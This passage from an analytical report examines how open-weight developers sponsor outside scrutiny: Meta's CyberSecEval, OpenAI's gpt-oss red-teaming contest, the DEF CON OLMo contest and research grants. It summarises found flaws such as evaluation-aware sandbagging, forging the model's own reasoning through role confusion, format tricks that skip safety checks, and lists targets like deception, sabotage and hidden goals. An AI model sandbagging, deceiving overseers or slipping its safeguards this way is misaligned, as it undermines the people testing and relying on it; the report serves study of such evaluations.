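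| Insecure code, autocomplete | 45 | 42% | 33% | 44% |
| Harmful help with attacks | 23 | 35% | 4% | 35% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

With 45 items, each insecure-code figure could be off by about 14 percentage points either way, so the table cannot rank these models, none of which is among the leading models of late 2026. The table does suggest that insecure code has not disappeared from the test since 2023, when the average was 30%. Newer models may really write risky code, or they may write longer answers that give the detector more to match. Finding out which would require having people read the code or running it in tests.

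Inspect Evals also reports prompt injection scores of 0.09 to 0.22. These are probably the shares of attacks that worked, which would put them below most of the rates Meta reported in 2024, but each score comes from only 23 items.

### Where Meta's interests matter

Meta's CyberSecEval results did not consistently favor its Llama models. Llama 3 was the best at refusing attack requests in version 2, and using Llama models to write and judge the prompts may have helped. Waibl and colleagues saw a Mistral model benefit from prompts written by another Mistral model. But Meta also published Code Llama's 70% false refusal rate, and in version 3 it reported that Llama 3 was more likely than competing models to abuse a code interpreter.

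The conflict of interest matters more in tests of dangerous abilities. A company about to release a model's weights will find a low hacking score reassuring, and testing the model without tools makes a low score more likely. The company may choose a simple test without bad faith, because simple tests are also cheaper. Wan and colleagues knew about Naptime and listed the lack of tools and fine-tuning as a limitation, but still judged the risk of autonomous attacks with Llama 3 to be low. Anyone who downloads Llama 3 can add tools or fine-tune it, so Meta left out the conditions that mattered most for a decision about releasing the weights.

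Meta also chose the standard for acceptable risk. On phishing, for example, Wan and colleagues reasoned that Llama was unlikely to be more dangerous than models already available to the public. If every developer applied that standard, their models could all become more dangerous together without any failing.

Meta's proposed remedies have a similar problem. Wan and colleagues recommend Code Shield, Meta's filter for insecure code, which uses the same Insecure Code Detector that scores the test. Suppose the detector flags 300 of 1,000 answers and Code Shield blocks them all. The remaining 700 would get a perfect score, although by the earlier calculation about 77 of them (11%) would still be insecure. The test can't catch the insecure answers that Code Shield misses because both use the same detector.

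### What openness corrects

The strongest argument for Meta's approach is that it published the tests under a permissive licence, so competitors could rerun them. Project Zero did so without Meta's cooperation, and found both the restrictive prompt and the faulty items within about two months. But by then Meta had released Llama 3, and it could not have taken the weights back if the new scores had revealed a serious danger.

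Rerunning the suite is affordable. The maintainers of Inspect Evals estimate that running all eight of the suite's tests, which have nearly 8,000 items, would cost about $193 for GPT-5.4 and $213 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They replaced the default judge with GPT-4.1 for their report. They also corrected an error in their own scoring software, which had recorded some unreadable verdicts as zeros.

Researchers have adopted parts of the suite too. *LLMSecCode* (2024), a framework for evaluating how securely models write code, covers CyberSecEval among its benchmarks. *SEEK* (2026) introduces a method for generating safer code and reports that 665 of its 837 answers, or 79.45%, passed Meta's detector. This use gives the test more influence but doesn't make it more accurate, because the researchers inherit any mistakes in its rules. The newest version seems to have been less widely adopted among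 AI developers. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed only one result for CyberSecEval 4, which Microsoft had reported for its own model, though such lists are often incomplete.

Meta has since collaborated with an outside security company, Irregular, whose *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes testing the model on multi-stage attacks and other hacking tasks. Irregular wrote the tests, which removes one conflict of interest. But the tests are proprietary, so a competitor cannot search them for the kind of fault that Project Zero found in Meta's own tests.

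## Do prize contests find flaws the developer did not ask about?

Outsiders who used Gemma Scope and Purple Llama mostly found faults in the sponsors' tools and tests. In August 2025 OpenAI instead asked outsiders to find flaws in a released model, gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models. It offered ten prizes of $50,000 through a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions.

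Entrants had three weeks from the model's release on 5 August. According to the contest page, *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), each team could report up to five issues and had to explain how it found them. Teams also had to supply the prompts, the model's outputs and a way to reproduce the issues. They could use any method that did not retrain the model or alter its weights.

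OpenAI listed nine topics of interest:

- Reward hacking: exploiting a flawed measure of success, for example with confident but false answers.
- Deception: knowingly giving false information to achieve a goal.
- Hidden motivations: pursuing a secret goal while appearing to comply.
- Sabotage: deliberately corrupting files or spoiling a task.
- Inappropriate tool use: using software tools destructively in response to harmless requests.
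- Data exfiltration: leaking secrets or training data.
- Sandbagging: hiding abilities during a test.
- Evaluation awareness: behaving more safely when a test seems to be under way.
- Chain-of-thought issues: leaving things out of the written reasoning that comes before an answer, or disclosing something harmful in it.

Most of these topics concern a model that works against its users or developers, and few concern a user who wants help with something harmful, which is the more familiar subject of red teaming. The page listed the topics as examples, so entrants could submit other kinds of flaws.

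### How the judges scored an issue

The judges rated each issue from 0 to 10 on five scales, of which only severity and breadth measure harm. The other three were novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. The page gives no weights, but suppose the judges simply added the scores for these two invented issues:

| Issue | Severity | Breadth | Novelty | Reproducibility | Method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
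| Known flaw that exposes sensitive data of millions | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| New kind of flaw that causes moderate harm to thousands | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 29 |

The less harmful flaw scores higher because it is new. That is reasonable for a contest meant to produce research, but a company that used the same scores to decide what to repair first would wrongly start with the less harmful flaw.

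OpenAI supplied three of the seven judges. The others were Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Outsiders therefore had a majority, though two of them worked for OpenAI's competitors.

### How many people took part

Published figures for the contest range from about 200 to nearly 6,000 because they count different things. One entrant's saved copy of the contest page showed 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (Munich Center for Machine Learning, 2025) later reported more than 5,900 participants and a ranking of over 600. Holistic AI (2025), a company that won a prize, refers to more than 600 submissions in one place and more than 600 teams in another.

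Turkmenportal (2025) says each team could have up to five people and make only one submission, so the last two figures are compatible. The saved page probably dates from before a rush at the deadline. So about 5,900 people signed up, and just over 600 teams submitted something. Even if every team had five members, those teams would include only a little over 3,000 people, and many were probably smaller. Most of those who signed up may never have submitted anything.

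### What the honoured entries found

Besides the ten prizes, the judges gave honourable mentions. Four of the honoured entries found different types of flaw:

- Different behaviour under test. The judges praised an entry by Nils Durner for its work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", as Durner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, reports. This combines two of OpenAI's topics.
- Failures that appear only in agents. Holistic AI worked with University College London on its winning entry. One type of attack succeeded 67% of the time when gpt-oss-20b worked as an agent that could use tools and delegate tasks, and never when the team tested the model alone. The entry overlaps with inappropriate tool use, but OpenAI had defined that topic as harm from harmless requests.
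- Confusion about who wrote a text. Charles Ye and a teammate found that the model could treat text from a user as its own reasoning about policy, according to Durner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. OpenAI's chain-of-thought topic is related, but it covered what a model omits or discloses in its reasoning, not reasoning that somebody else has forged.
- Safety reasoning that depends on format. *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails*, which received an honourable mention, shows that small changes to the structure of a conversation can make the model skip its safety checks. None of the nine topics covers this.

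One of these entries falls clearly within OpenAI's list, two overlap with it and one lies outside it. Four entries are too few to estimate proportions for the whole contest, but they show that the judges rewarded flaws OpenAI had not suggested. Counting by label would be less reliable because entrants labeled their findings differently. One entrant, on Ready Tensor, filed five findings under "official competition categories", while 0bserver07, in *Unit420*, used new names such as "authority override".

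At least one finding also applied to another model. Durner reports that the confusion about authorship affected OpenAI's closed model o4-mini too. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes further tests on both gpt-oss models, o4-mini and the GPT-5 series. Holistic AI also says tests on other models supported its conclusion about agents.

The o4-mini result suggests that open weights can help outsiders study flaws that also affect closed models, a benefit the many-eyes argument usually leaves out. Ye's team trained a classifier on gpt-oss-20b's activations to check that the model was representing the user's text as its own reasoning. Outsiders could not have run this check on o4-mini itself, but OpenAI can still change that model.

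OpenAI had already reported the general weakness in the gpt-oss model card, the document that describes the models' tests and limits. Both models were worse than o4-mini at putting a developer's instructions above a user's. In one test of how well models kept users from overriding such instructions, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.639 and o4-mini scored 0.917. Ye's team found a new way to exploit this kind of weakness and partly explained it.

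OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of changes it made because of the contest. Durner's account of the closing workshop, where 15 teams presented their work, mentions none. Neither does OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), although it describes changes that outside reviewers prompted elsewhere. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, but that is a separate classifier, not a repaired gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI may have used the findings to train later models without announcing it, but outsiders cannot check this.

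### Mistakes that survived the judging

After receiving his honourable mention, Durner announced that a chart in his entry was wrong. The chart showed how a change in prompting affected the number of requests the model did not refuse, but he had compared the result with the wrong baseline, which reversed the apparent direction of the effect.

The judges had praised a different part of the entry, so the mistake may not have affected the award. But a reader who relied on the entry would have come away believing the opposite of the truth on that point. Durner promised a longer report with the exact prompts, code and other material needed to repeat the work. He also found that results varied greatly between companies hosting the model, and even between runs.

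Seven judges had 16 days to assess more than 600 entries, each of which could contain five issues. Even if only one judge read each entry, that is about 86 entries per judge, so they could hardly have rerun all the experiments. Entrants could also make their findings sound more serious than they were. The Unit420 entry rated its own findings 7 to 9 on a severity scale where 5 already meant serious harm, such as exposing sensitive personal data.

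Judges also had to decide which findings were new without a complete record of what was already known. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), a paper based on one team's entry, compares its findings with three attacks that others had already discussed publicly. The team asked the inventors of one attack for their code but got no reply before the deadline, so it rebuilt the attack from a blog post. If the rebuilt version was weaker than the original, the team's own attacks would look better than they should.

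### How DEF CON settled what counts as a flaw

A year earlier, in August 2024, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took part in a contest with a different design. Hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas spent two days looking for flaws in its open model OLMo, which ran with a safety filter called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) counts 495 participants and 200 flaw reports. The organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 fund.

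A behaviour counted as a flaw if it was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted OLMo's model card. The organisers had deliberately put unachievable claims in the card so that hackers would have plenty to disprove. The judges came from Ai2 and its partner UL Research Institutes, so the developer had more control over the verdicts than OpenAI did in its contest.

The main dispute was over what evidence hackers had to provide. Many submitted a single prompt that produced a harmful answer, as they might report a single hole in ordinary software. The judges replied that every language model fails sometimes and that they wanted evidence of a systematic failure. During the first day, they compromised by offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Hackers could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller reward, so the judges stopped paying for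 single jailbreaks at the end of that day.

These decisions frustrated one security engineer, who relied heavily on jailbreaks. After several discussions with the judges, he collected enough evidence to win two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments and the later, stricter standard. Volunteers also helped participants argue their case to the judges, which would be harder to do for 600 teams online.

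The winner of the prize for best single submission looked for something missing from the model card. In an account for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the winner describes asking OLMo about laws that did not exist and receiving confident summaries of them. The judges wanted 20 different prompts instead of the original eight, and after receiving them added a warning to the model card that OLMo's advice could not replace a qualified professional's. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that another Ai2 document had already ruled out legal advice, but the participants had not seen it.

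OpenAI's contest apparently led to no such public correction. A model card is one of the few things a developer can correct for everyone after releasing the weights, although changing it doesn't repair the model and careless users may never read it.

The DEF CON organisers recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not submit only the model's failures. OpenAI's entrants could run gpt-oss-20b on their own computers, so the judges had to rely on what each team chose to submit. But the DEF CON organisers' control also caused a problem, because they had set WildGuard to ask OLMo for a refusal instead of blocking harmful requests outright. This made jailbreaks easier, so some reports reflected the event's settings more than the model.

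### Large prizes and fixed questions

Some contests set the question in advance, so the judges have less to decide. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, held one with the UK AI Security Institute, co-sponsored by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI (2025) also announced a bounty for its closed model GPT-5 in the same month as the gpt-oss contest, and accepted applications only from people with relevant experience.

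| Contest | Target | Money | What earned a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Kaggle | gpt-oss-20b | Ten prizes of $50,000 | New, well-documented flaws of any kind |
| DEF CON | OLMo with WildGuard | $7,400, including $50 and $500 awards | Behaviour that contradicted the model card |
| Gray Swan | Several models | $171,800 among 161 people | Making models misbehave in set ways, often or first |
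| GPT-5 bounty | GPT-5 | $25,000 top prize | One prompt that got answers to ten dangerous questions |

Gray Swan's winners received an average of about $1,067, while about 98% of the teams in OpenAI's Kaggle contest received no money. Large prizes encourage teams to spend weeks on a polished report, and small ones encourage them to submit many quick findings. A fixed question makes judging easier, since judges only have to check whether a prompt gets all ten answers, but it also excludes other flaws. Nobody could have won the GPT-5 bounty by discovering that the model invents laws, for example.

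### The question OpenAI kept for itself

The Kaggle contest covered neither the larger gpt-oss-120b nor retraining, the risk most specific to open weights. OpenAI had studied both before the release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing. They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

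The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained model scored similarly to o3 and about 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek's open model R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models. They did not retrain the competing models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

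Three outside reviewers checked the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to OpenAI's model card, they made 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent, and the company acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. Some of those 11 led OpenAI to change its experiments, for example by adding training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures and rerunning a faulty test.

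METR's own account (2025) shows that the review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR listed eight as implemented in its table and described another as partly addressed in its text. In that one, METR had asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not disclose them, so METR could not check whether the retrained model had stayed below them.

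Contest entrants could publish freely after the deadline but could not win anything by studying retraining. The reviewers who did examine retraining needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR, one of these reviewers, had signed a nondisclosure agreement. It says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI made it remove a reference to differences between a confidential draft and the published study.

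OpenAI says it asked for a review instead of independent experiments because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary equipment and skills. The contest's whole $500,000 fund would have paid for at most half of the computing that Wallace and colleagues assumed, which supports OpenAI's reason, but the cost does not explain why the thresholds had to stay secret.

### Weedon's criticism against the results

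Weedon thought a search for novelty might neglect known harms, including child sexual abuse material, misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots and poor performance in some languages. None of the four honoured entries described above is mainly about these harms, and the scoring gave teams a reason to avoid them. Some of the entries are still relevant to known harms, because a way around a model's safety training might let someone produce several kinds of harmful material.

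The results give less support to a broader worry, that OpenAI's list would decide what people found. The judges honoured at least one entry outside the list. But they saw only what teams chose to submit. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) suggest that instructions matter before judging begins. They had a language model write attacks on five open-weight models under 45 sets of instructions. Naming a different type of harm changed an attack's odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as attacking a different model (about 1.31).

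Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions don't mention. But their study used no human attackers and offered no prize. It measured how often attacks succeeded, not whether listing topics draws people away from others.

DEF CON illustrates Weedon's point about languages more directly. The judges had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean, so on the second day they accepted only reports in English. The CSET author had won a first bounty with Japanese and Korean prompts, and the new rule excluded any more findings like it. The organisers made the rule because they lacked judges who could read other languages, not because they had decided that failures in those languages were unimportant.

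In August 2025, Weedon also asked how OpenAI would act on the findings. The company has said nothing about this since, which makes the criticism stronger now.

### Newcomers and automated attackers

OpenAI's prize fund comes to about $830 per entry, which is cheap for a report that other people can try to reproduce. Several teams turned their entries into research papers. *Mind the Gap* (2025), by Holistic AI's team, describes how the team divided one run of its test system into 29 separate actions, and links to the data. But OpenAI pays only the winners, so entrants have to cover the cost of the work first, unlike researchers with grants.

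Contests can also bring in people from other fields. Victoria Westerhoff, who directs AI red teaming at Microsoft, told a conference panel that excitement about AI could bring new kinds of people into cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) gives people from neuroscience and national security as examples. At DEF CON, several hackers who had never assembled statistical evidence about a model learned to do so in two days. Durner, who says he is not strong in statistics, used GPT-5 to choose suitable tests and then rejected some findings that had looked significant. But not all the honoured teams in OpenAI's contest were newcomers, since they included a university research group and a company that sells AI governance software.

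Automated systems now compete with people at finding some kinds of flaw. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models and tests it on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest, with the human-written attacks removed. The paper calls GPT-Red state of the art but cautions that the result does not make it better than human red-teamers in general. The contest scenarios gave GPT-Red a target and a goal, whereas the prize-winning report on legal advice at DEF CON began when someone noticed that the model card had left out a way people might use OLMo.

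## Who receives research grants, computing credits and academic access, and on what terms?

Unlike OpenAI's contest, a grant pays before the work starts, so the sponsor chooses among projects before anyone knows what they will find. Google, Meta and NVIDIA have all offered money or computing to researchers who use their open models. (NVIDIA is best known for its AI processors, but it also publishes a family of models called Nemotron.)

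### The main schemes

Google has offered cloud credits alongside some Gemma releases. Google's *Gemma 2 is now available to researchers and developers* invited academics to apply by 9 August 2024. The next offer, in Google's *Introducing Gemma 3*, was worth $10,000 per award and was open for four weeks in March and April 2025. Its eligibility rules, quoted in *Google Releases Gemma 3* (Paramkusham, 2025), limited the credits to people at academic institutions and left the awards to "Google's discretion". Google's April 2026 launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, mentions no academic credits, only a Kaggle challenge to build useful products.

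Academics in any field can also apply for Google's general research credits, which expire after 365 days. Under Google's *Application guidelines*, faculty and postdoctoral researchers can receive one award of up to $5,000, and PhD students can receive up to $1,000 a year.

Meta's Llama Impact Grants give cash to organisations that use Llama to address a social problem. The *Llama 3.1 Impact Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2024) set out the rules for the second round. In 2024, Meta also offered university researchers money to write new tests for language models through a separate program, described in its *Large Language Model (LLM) Evaluation Research Grant*. Meta also runs a community for professors, with online forums and workshops. Meta's *AI research community* lists the community's purposes as feedback on Meta's approach to openness and research that supports "Meta's future model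 development".

NVIDIA gives time on its processors. In March 2026 it issued one *Call for Proposals* on training and developing models and another on AI agents and the software that runs models. The program has since closed to new applicants, according to NVIDIA's *Academic Grant Program*.

| | Gemma 3 Academic Program | Google Cloud research credits | Llama 3.1 Impact Grants | Meta evaluation grants | NVIDIA academic grants |
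|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000 in credits | Up to $5,000 in credits | Up to $500,000 | Up to four awards of $200,000 | Up to 30,000 processor hours |
| Who can apply | Academic researchers | Faculty, postdocs, PhD students, non-profit labs | Organisations at least a year old | Full-time faculty | Full-time faculty |
| Who selects | Google | Google | Meta and partners | Meta and partners | NVIDIA panel |
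| Topics | Research based on Gemma 3 | Any field | Social uses of Llama | Reasoning, social intelligence, agents | Set themes, including safety |
| Reporting | Not in the announcement | Acknowledgement suggested | Annual report | Annual report | Publications, talks, code and data |
| Publication | Not in the announcement | No stated limit | Recipient owns the work, Meta may also publish it | Results must be public | Acknowledge NVIDIA |
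| Status | Closed in April 2025 | Apparently open | Closed in December 2024 | Closed in September 2024 | Closed to new applicants |

OpenAI and the Chinese developers of open models may have comparable schemes, so the table does not show which companies give the most. Meta's most recent impact grants, worth nearly $2 million, are for projects that use its AI glasses. According to Meta's *AI Glasses*, several teams of Meta employees score the applications.

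### What the computing buys

The companies argue that they are supplying something academics lack. Google's *日本語版 Gemma 2 2B を公開*, which announces a Japanese version of Gemma, says open models depend on a wider community, which is why Google provides researchers with computing and credits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, similarly says his company's academic grants give researchers "access to the latest and leading AI models". Anyone can already access an open-weight model, so the argument depends on the cost of running it.

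Rough arithmetic supports the companies. If an hour on one 80-gigabyte processor costs $4, Google's $10,000 would buy 2,500 hours, or about 104 days of continuous use. Google advertised Gemma 3 as a model that runs on a single processor, so a small group could test it thoroughly for that money. In the notice *Awarded Google's Gemma Academic Program*, a researcher who received $5,000 in credits welcomes the chance to train and experiment with language models.

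At the same assumed price, NVIDIA's largest award would be worth $120,000. That would pay for a good deal of fine-tuning but is far below the $1 million of computing that Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker. These awards are large enough for many useful safety studies, but too small to check a developer's worst-case tests independently.

NVIDIA's hours also expire six months after the award, and a recipient can use at most eight processors at once:

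30,000 hours ÷ 8 processors = 3,750 hours each, or about 156 days

To use the full award, a team has to keep all eight processors busy 86% of the time for six months. A team that spends its first two months hiring a student and writing code could use only about 23,000 processor-hours and would forfeit the rest. The deadline favours groups that already have staff and working code, although the companies' argument is mostly about small groups.

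### Who received the grants

Meta named its first Llama grant winners in *Announcing the inaugural Llama Impact Grant and Llama Impact Innovation Award recipients* (2024). Three projects won $500,000 each and a runner-up won $300,000. The projects covered teaching, advice for farmers, clinical trials and maternal health. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute planned to use Llama 3 to match patients with suitable trials, according to Meta's *How Our Llama Grant Recipients Are Tackling Global Issues* (2024).

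Meta's *Fostering Innovation and Economic Opportunity* (2025) lists ten more recipients, who shared over $1.5 million in the second round. Their projects include a hurricane-warning app in Mexico, a search for new antibiotics in Italy and a tool for catching counterfeiters in Türkiye.

| Meta program | Named projects | Build or apply something with Llama | Examine a model's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
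| Llama Impact Grants, first round | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama Impact Grants, second round | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Evaluation grants | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The count excludes both the Innovation Awards that Meta gave alongside the first round and regional grants such as the $20,000 awards reported in Bizcommunity's *SA AI startups win Meta, Data Science Africa's Llama Impact Grant*. Those $20,000 awards also supported uses of Llama in fields such as healthcare and farming.

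For its impact grants, Meta asked for applications of Llama, but some recipients will still need to test the model closely. Doses AI, a British company in the second round, is building a robotic pharmacy that uses Llama to process prescriptions. A pharmacist makes the final check, but a misread prescription could still hurt someone. Meta requires only an annual report on how recipients used the money and what they achieved with it, so Doses AI would not have to tell other Llama users if it discovered that the model often misreads dosages.

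The evaluation grants were more likely to produce scrutiny, because a test can expose weaknesses. The four finalists proposed tests of regional knowledge in more than 100 languages, tests of complex and legal reasoning, a set of programming tasks, and AI agents that reason about images. Caltech's *Georgia Gkioxari Receives LLM Evaluation Research Grant* (2025) confirms one of the awards. None of the four is mainly about safety, though the language project could help with poor performance in some languages, one of the known problems that Weedon feared OpenAI's contest would neglect.

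No similar count is possible for Gemma. Google's *Gemma Open Models* confirms that the company awarded credits to academics, but Google does not appear to have published the recipients' names. NVIDIA's program page does not list recipients either.

Google names the winners of its general academic awards, which are not tied to Gemma. In 2025 it supported 56 projects with up to $100,000 each and paired every recipient with a research sponsor inside the company. The list includes a project by Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich on how language models could violate people's privacy, and another on securing systems made of several AI agents. Google evidently pays outsiders to study the risks of AI, but it is much harder to find out whether its Gemma credits have paid for work on the risks of Gemma.

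### How terms limit independence without censorship

Meta's Llama grant terms and NVIDIA's two calls do not give either company the right to block a paper. Meta also required recipients of its evaluation grants to make all their results public. The companies have more influence over which studies begin, and over what a researcher can do after finding something unexpected, than over publication.

Sponsors first choose which topics to support. Meta's evaluation call had "three main areas: complex reasoning, emotional & social intelligence, and agentic behaviors". Safety came up within these areas, for example in a reference to adjusting an agent's "safety settings", but a proposal to test whether models give advice on weapons would have been hard to fit into the call. Meta also disqualified data written by AI models unless applicants disclosed it and justified its quality. This rule is sensible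 for a reasoning test, but it would have made applying harder for red teams that use one model to write attacks on another.

Of the schemes in the table, NVIDIA's most clearly invites criticism of the sponsor's own model. The company asked for tests that would reveal the "strengths, limitations, and failure modes" of Nemotron and other models, and its list of safety topics included jailbreaking, prompt injection and data theft.

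Recipients have less freedom to choose which model they use. Meta wanted Llama to be "a fundamental component" of every impact project. NVIDIA told applicants who work with AI models to include its own "wherever possible". This leaves room for comparisons with competitors' models but makes it harder to propose a study of those models alone. Meta's evaluation grants were unusual in allowing any permissively licensed model.

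Google's two credit schemes favour its own model without excluding others. While the Gemma 3 offer was open, a professor could apply for $10,000 in credits to study Gemma or up to $5,000 in credits to study anything, including Llama. Researchers can spend both kinds of credit only on Google's cloud, not on a student's salary or on people to read a model's answers, so the credits suit automated experiments better than studies with human participants. A cash grant of the same size would give researchers more choice of method.

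Researchers may also want to change direction partway through a project, but Meta's *Large Language Model Evaluation Research Grant Terms & Conditions* (2024) requires Meta's "prior written approval" for any spending outside the grant's purpose. For example, a team writing a test of mathematical reasoning might notice that one type of question makes Llama ignore its safety training. The team could report what it saw, but it would need Meta's permission to spend the rest of the grant investigating. Most funders have a similar rule to stop recipients from wasting money, but here Meta would be deciding whether to approve an investigation of a flaw in its own model.

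Recipients who hope for another award, or fear losing their current one, have a further reason to be careful. NVIDIA warns that failure to report publications and talks "will influence future award selection". The penalty is for failing to report, not for criticism, but the reporting requirement ensures that NVIDIA knows what past recipients have published when they apply again.

Meta pays the grant in a single sum but can demand some or all of it back at its "sole discretion". It can do this if, for example, the recipient breaks the terms or gives Meta a misleading report, or if Meta needs to protect the grant's purpose or its own other charitable activities. A large university could probably ignore that last reason, but a small charity that had already spent $100,000 might not be able to. Meta does not appear to have used the clause against a critic.

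Both sets of Meta terms prohibit spending the money on lobbying, then add broader wording in brackets that covers "efforts to advocate for changes to regulations, laws, or other government policies". The bracketed text looks like a leftover drafting note, and it leaves the scope of the ban unclear. Under the broader wording, a recipient could publish evidence that a model is dangerous but could not use the grant to write a submission asking a government to regulate it. Funders often restrict lobbying for ordinary legal reasons, but the restriction matters more when the funder is a company that might face the regulation.

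Recipients of the Llama grants also have to follow Llama's licence and acceptable use policy, which override the grant terms if they conflict over how someone uses the model. A red team that plans to ask Llama for dangerous instructions would therefore have to check the policy as well as the grant. Google removed the need for such a check with Gemma 4 by releasing it under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has no list of forbidden uses.

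### A safety study that NVIDIA supported

NVIDIA's program has supported at least one safety study. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) credits the program with supplying time on A100 processors, which are older than the H100. The researchers also had Canadian support from a research council grant, a research chair and a cybersecurity consortium.

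The award shows that NVIDIA was willing to support research on jailbreaks. But the models in the title come from OpenAI and DeepSeek, so the study does not test how NVIDIA treats criticism of Nemotron, and NVIDIA had no model of its own to repair. The funding statement omits the number of hours awarded, the award date and the original proposal. Without the proposal, readers cannot tell whether the researchers chose these models freely or adjusted their plans to suit the program.

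A more revealing case would be a grant that paid for criticism of the sponsor's own open model, followed by a response from the sponsor, but public examples are hard to find. They may be rare, or just hard to recognise, because readers usually have to search individual papers' acknowledgements to learn who paid. Critics of Gemma Scope are much easier to trace because they name the tool they used.

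Researchers can also study a model's safety without its developer's support. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a red-teaming study of Google's models, used computing from RunPod, a company that rents out processors.

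## Do these programs change which models and questions outsiders study?

Some grants require recipients to work on the sponsor's model. A company can also influence which model researchers choose by giving away tools for a particular model, which makes that model easier to study than others.

Suppose a university group has 1,000 GPU-hours (hours on one of the processors that run AI models), and each of its studies takes 200. One developer supplies free tools for looking inside its model. To study a competitor's model, the group would first have to use 800 GPU-hours to build similar tools, leaving enough for one study instead of five.

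Studies of the model with free tools: 1,000 / 200 = 5

Studies of the other model: (1,000 − 800) / 200 = 1

Although nobody has told the group what to study, it would have to give up four studies to work on the competitor's model, so it will probably choose the model with free tools unless it has a strong reason not to. If many small groups face the same trade-off, most of their research will be about that model.

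The effect is much weaker for a large group. A group with 10,000 hours could do 50 studies of the first model or 46 of the second, because it has to build the tools only once. The effect disappears for research that needs no special tools, such as testing a model with harmful prompts.

Building tools can also take far less than 800 hours. *SAFER* (2025), a study of how models that score answers represent safety, needed only about 15 hours on a gaming graphics card for its work with SAEs. For *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained 162 SAEs on one workstation, typically in 30 minutes to two hours each. If the invented group needed only 15 hours of training, it could complete nearly five studies of either model. But the 162 SAEs were each trained on about 74 million tokens, less than a fiftieth of what Lieberum and colleagues used for each SAE in Gemma Scope, so matching Google's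 training would take far more computing time.

### The reasons researchers give

Some researchers say that tools affected their choice of model. *Pando* (2026) tests interpretability methods on 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow known decision rules. The team chose that model for "fast iteration and compatibility with existing interpretability tooling", including Gemma Scope. The AxBench team had also preferred models with existing SAEs.

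A lack of ready-made tools doesn't always stop researchers from studying a model. *From Insight to Action* (2026), which used SAEs to select training data, found free ones for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 but none for Alibaba's Qwen3, so it trained its own.

The first models to get tools can also stay popular after other models have them, because a new method is easier to judge on a model with earlier results. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, notes that other researchers had already trained SAEs on every model it used.

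Other researchers chose models for reasons unrelated to sponsored tools. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) studies seven prominent model families, using the newest release of each in the largest version that fitted on a single processor. Gemma 3 27B met these criteria and would have met them without Gemma Scope. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a study of jailbreaks, cites popularity and low training costs as reasons for using Llama and Qwen. These examples show that free tools influence some choices, but they don't show how often this happens.

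### Which models appear in published research

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides the largest count of models used in research. It searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used a language model between January 2023 and June 2026. It separated papers that used one model family from those that used several. Using only one family is a clearer choice, since a researcher who compares ten may include a model just for completeness.

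| Model family | Developer | Share of single-family papers, January–June 2026 | Share of multi-family papers, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 0.7% | 6.4% |

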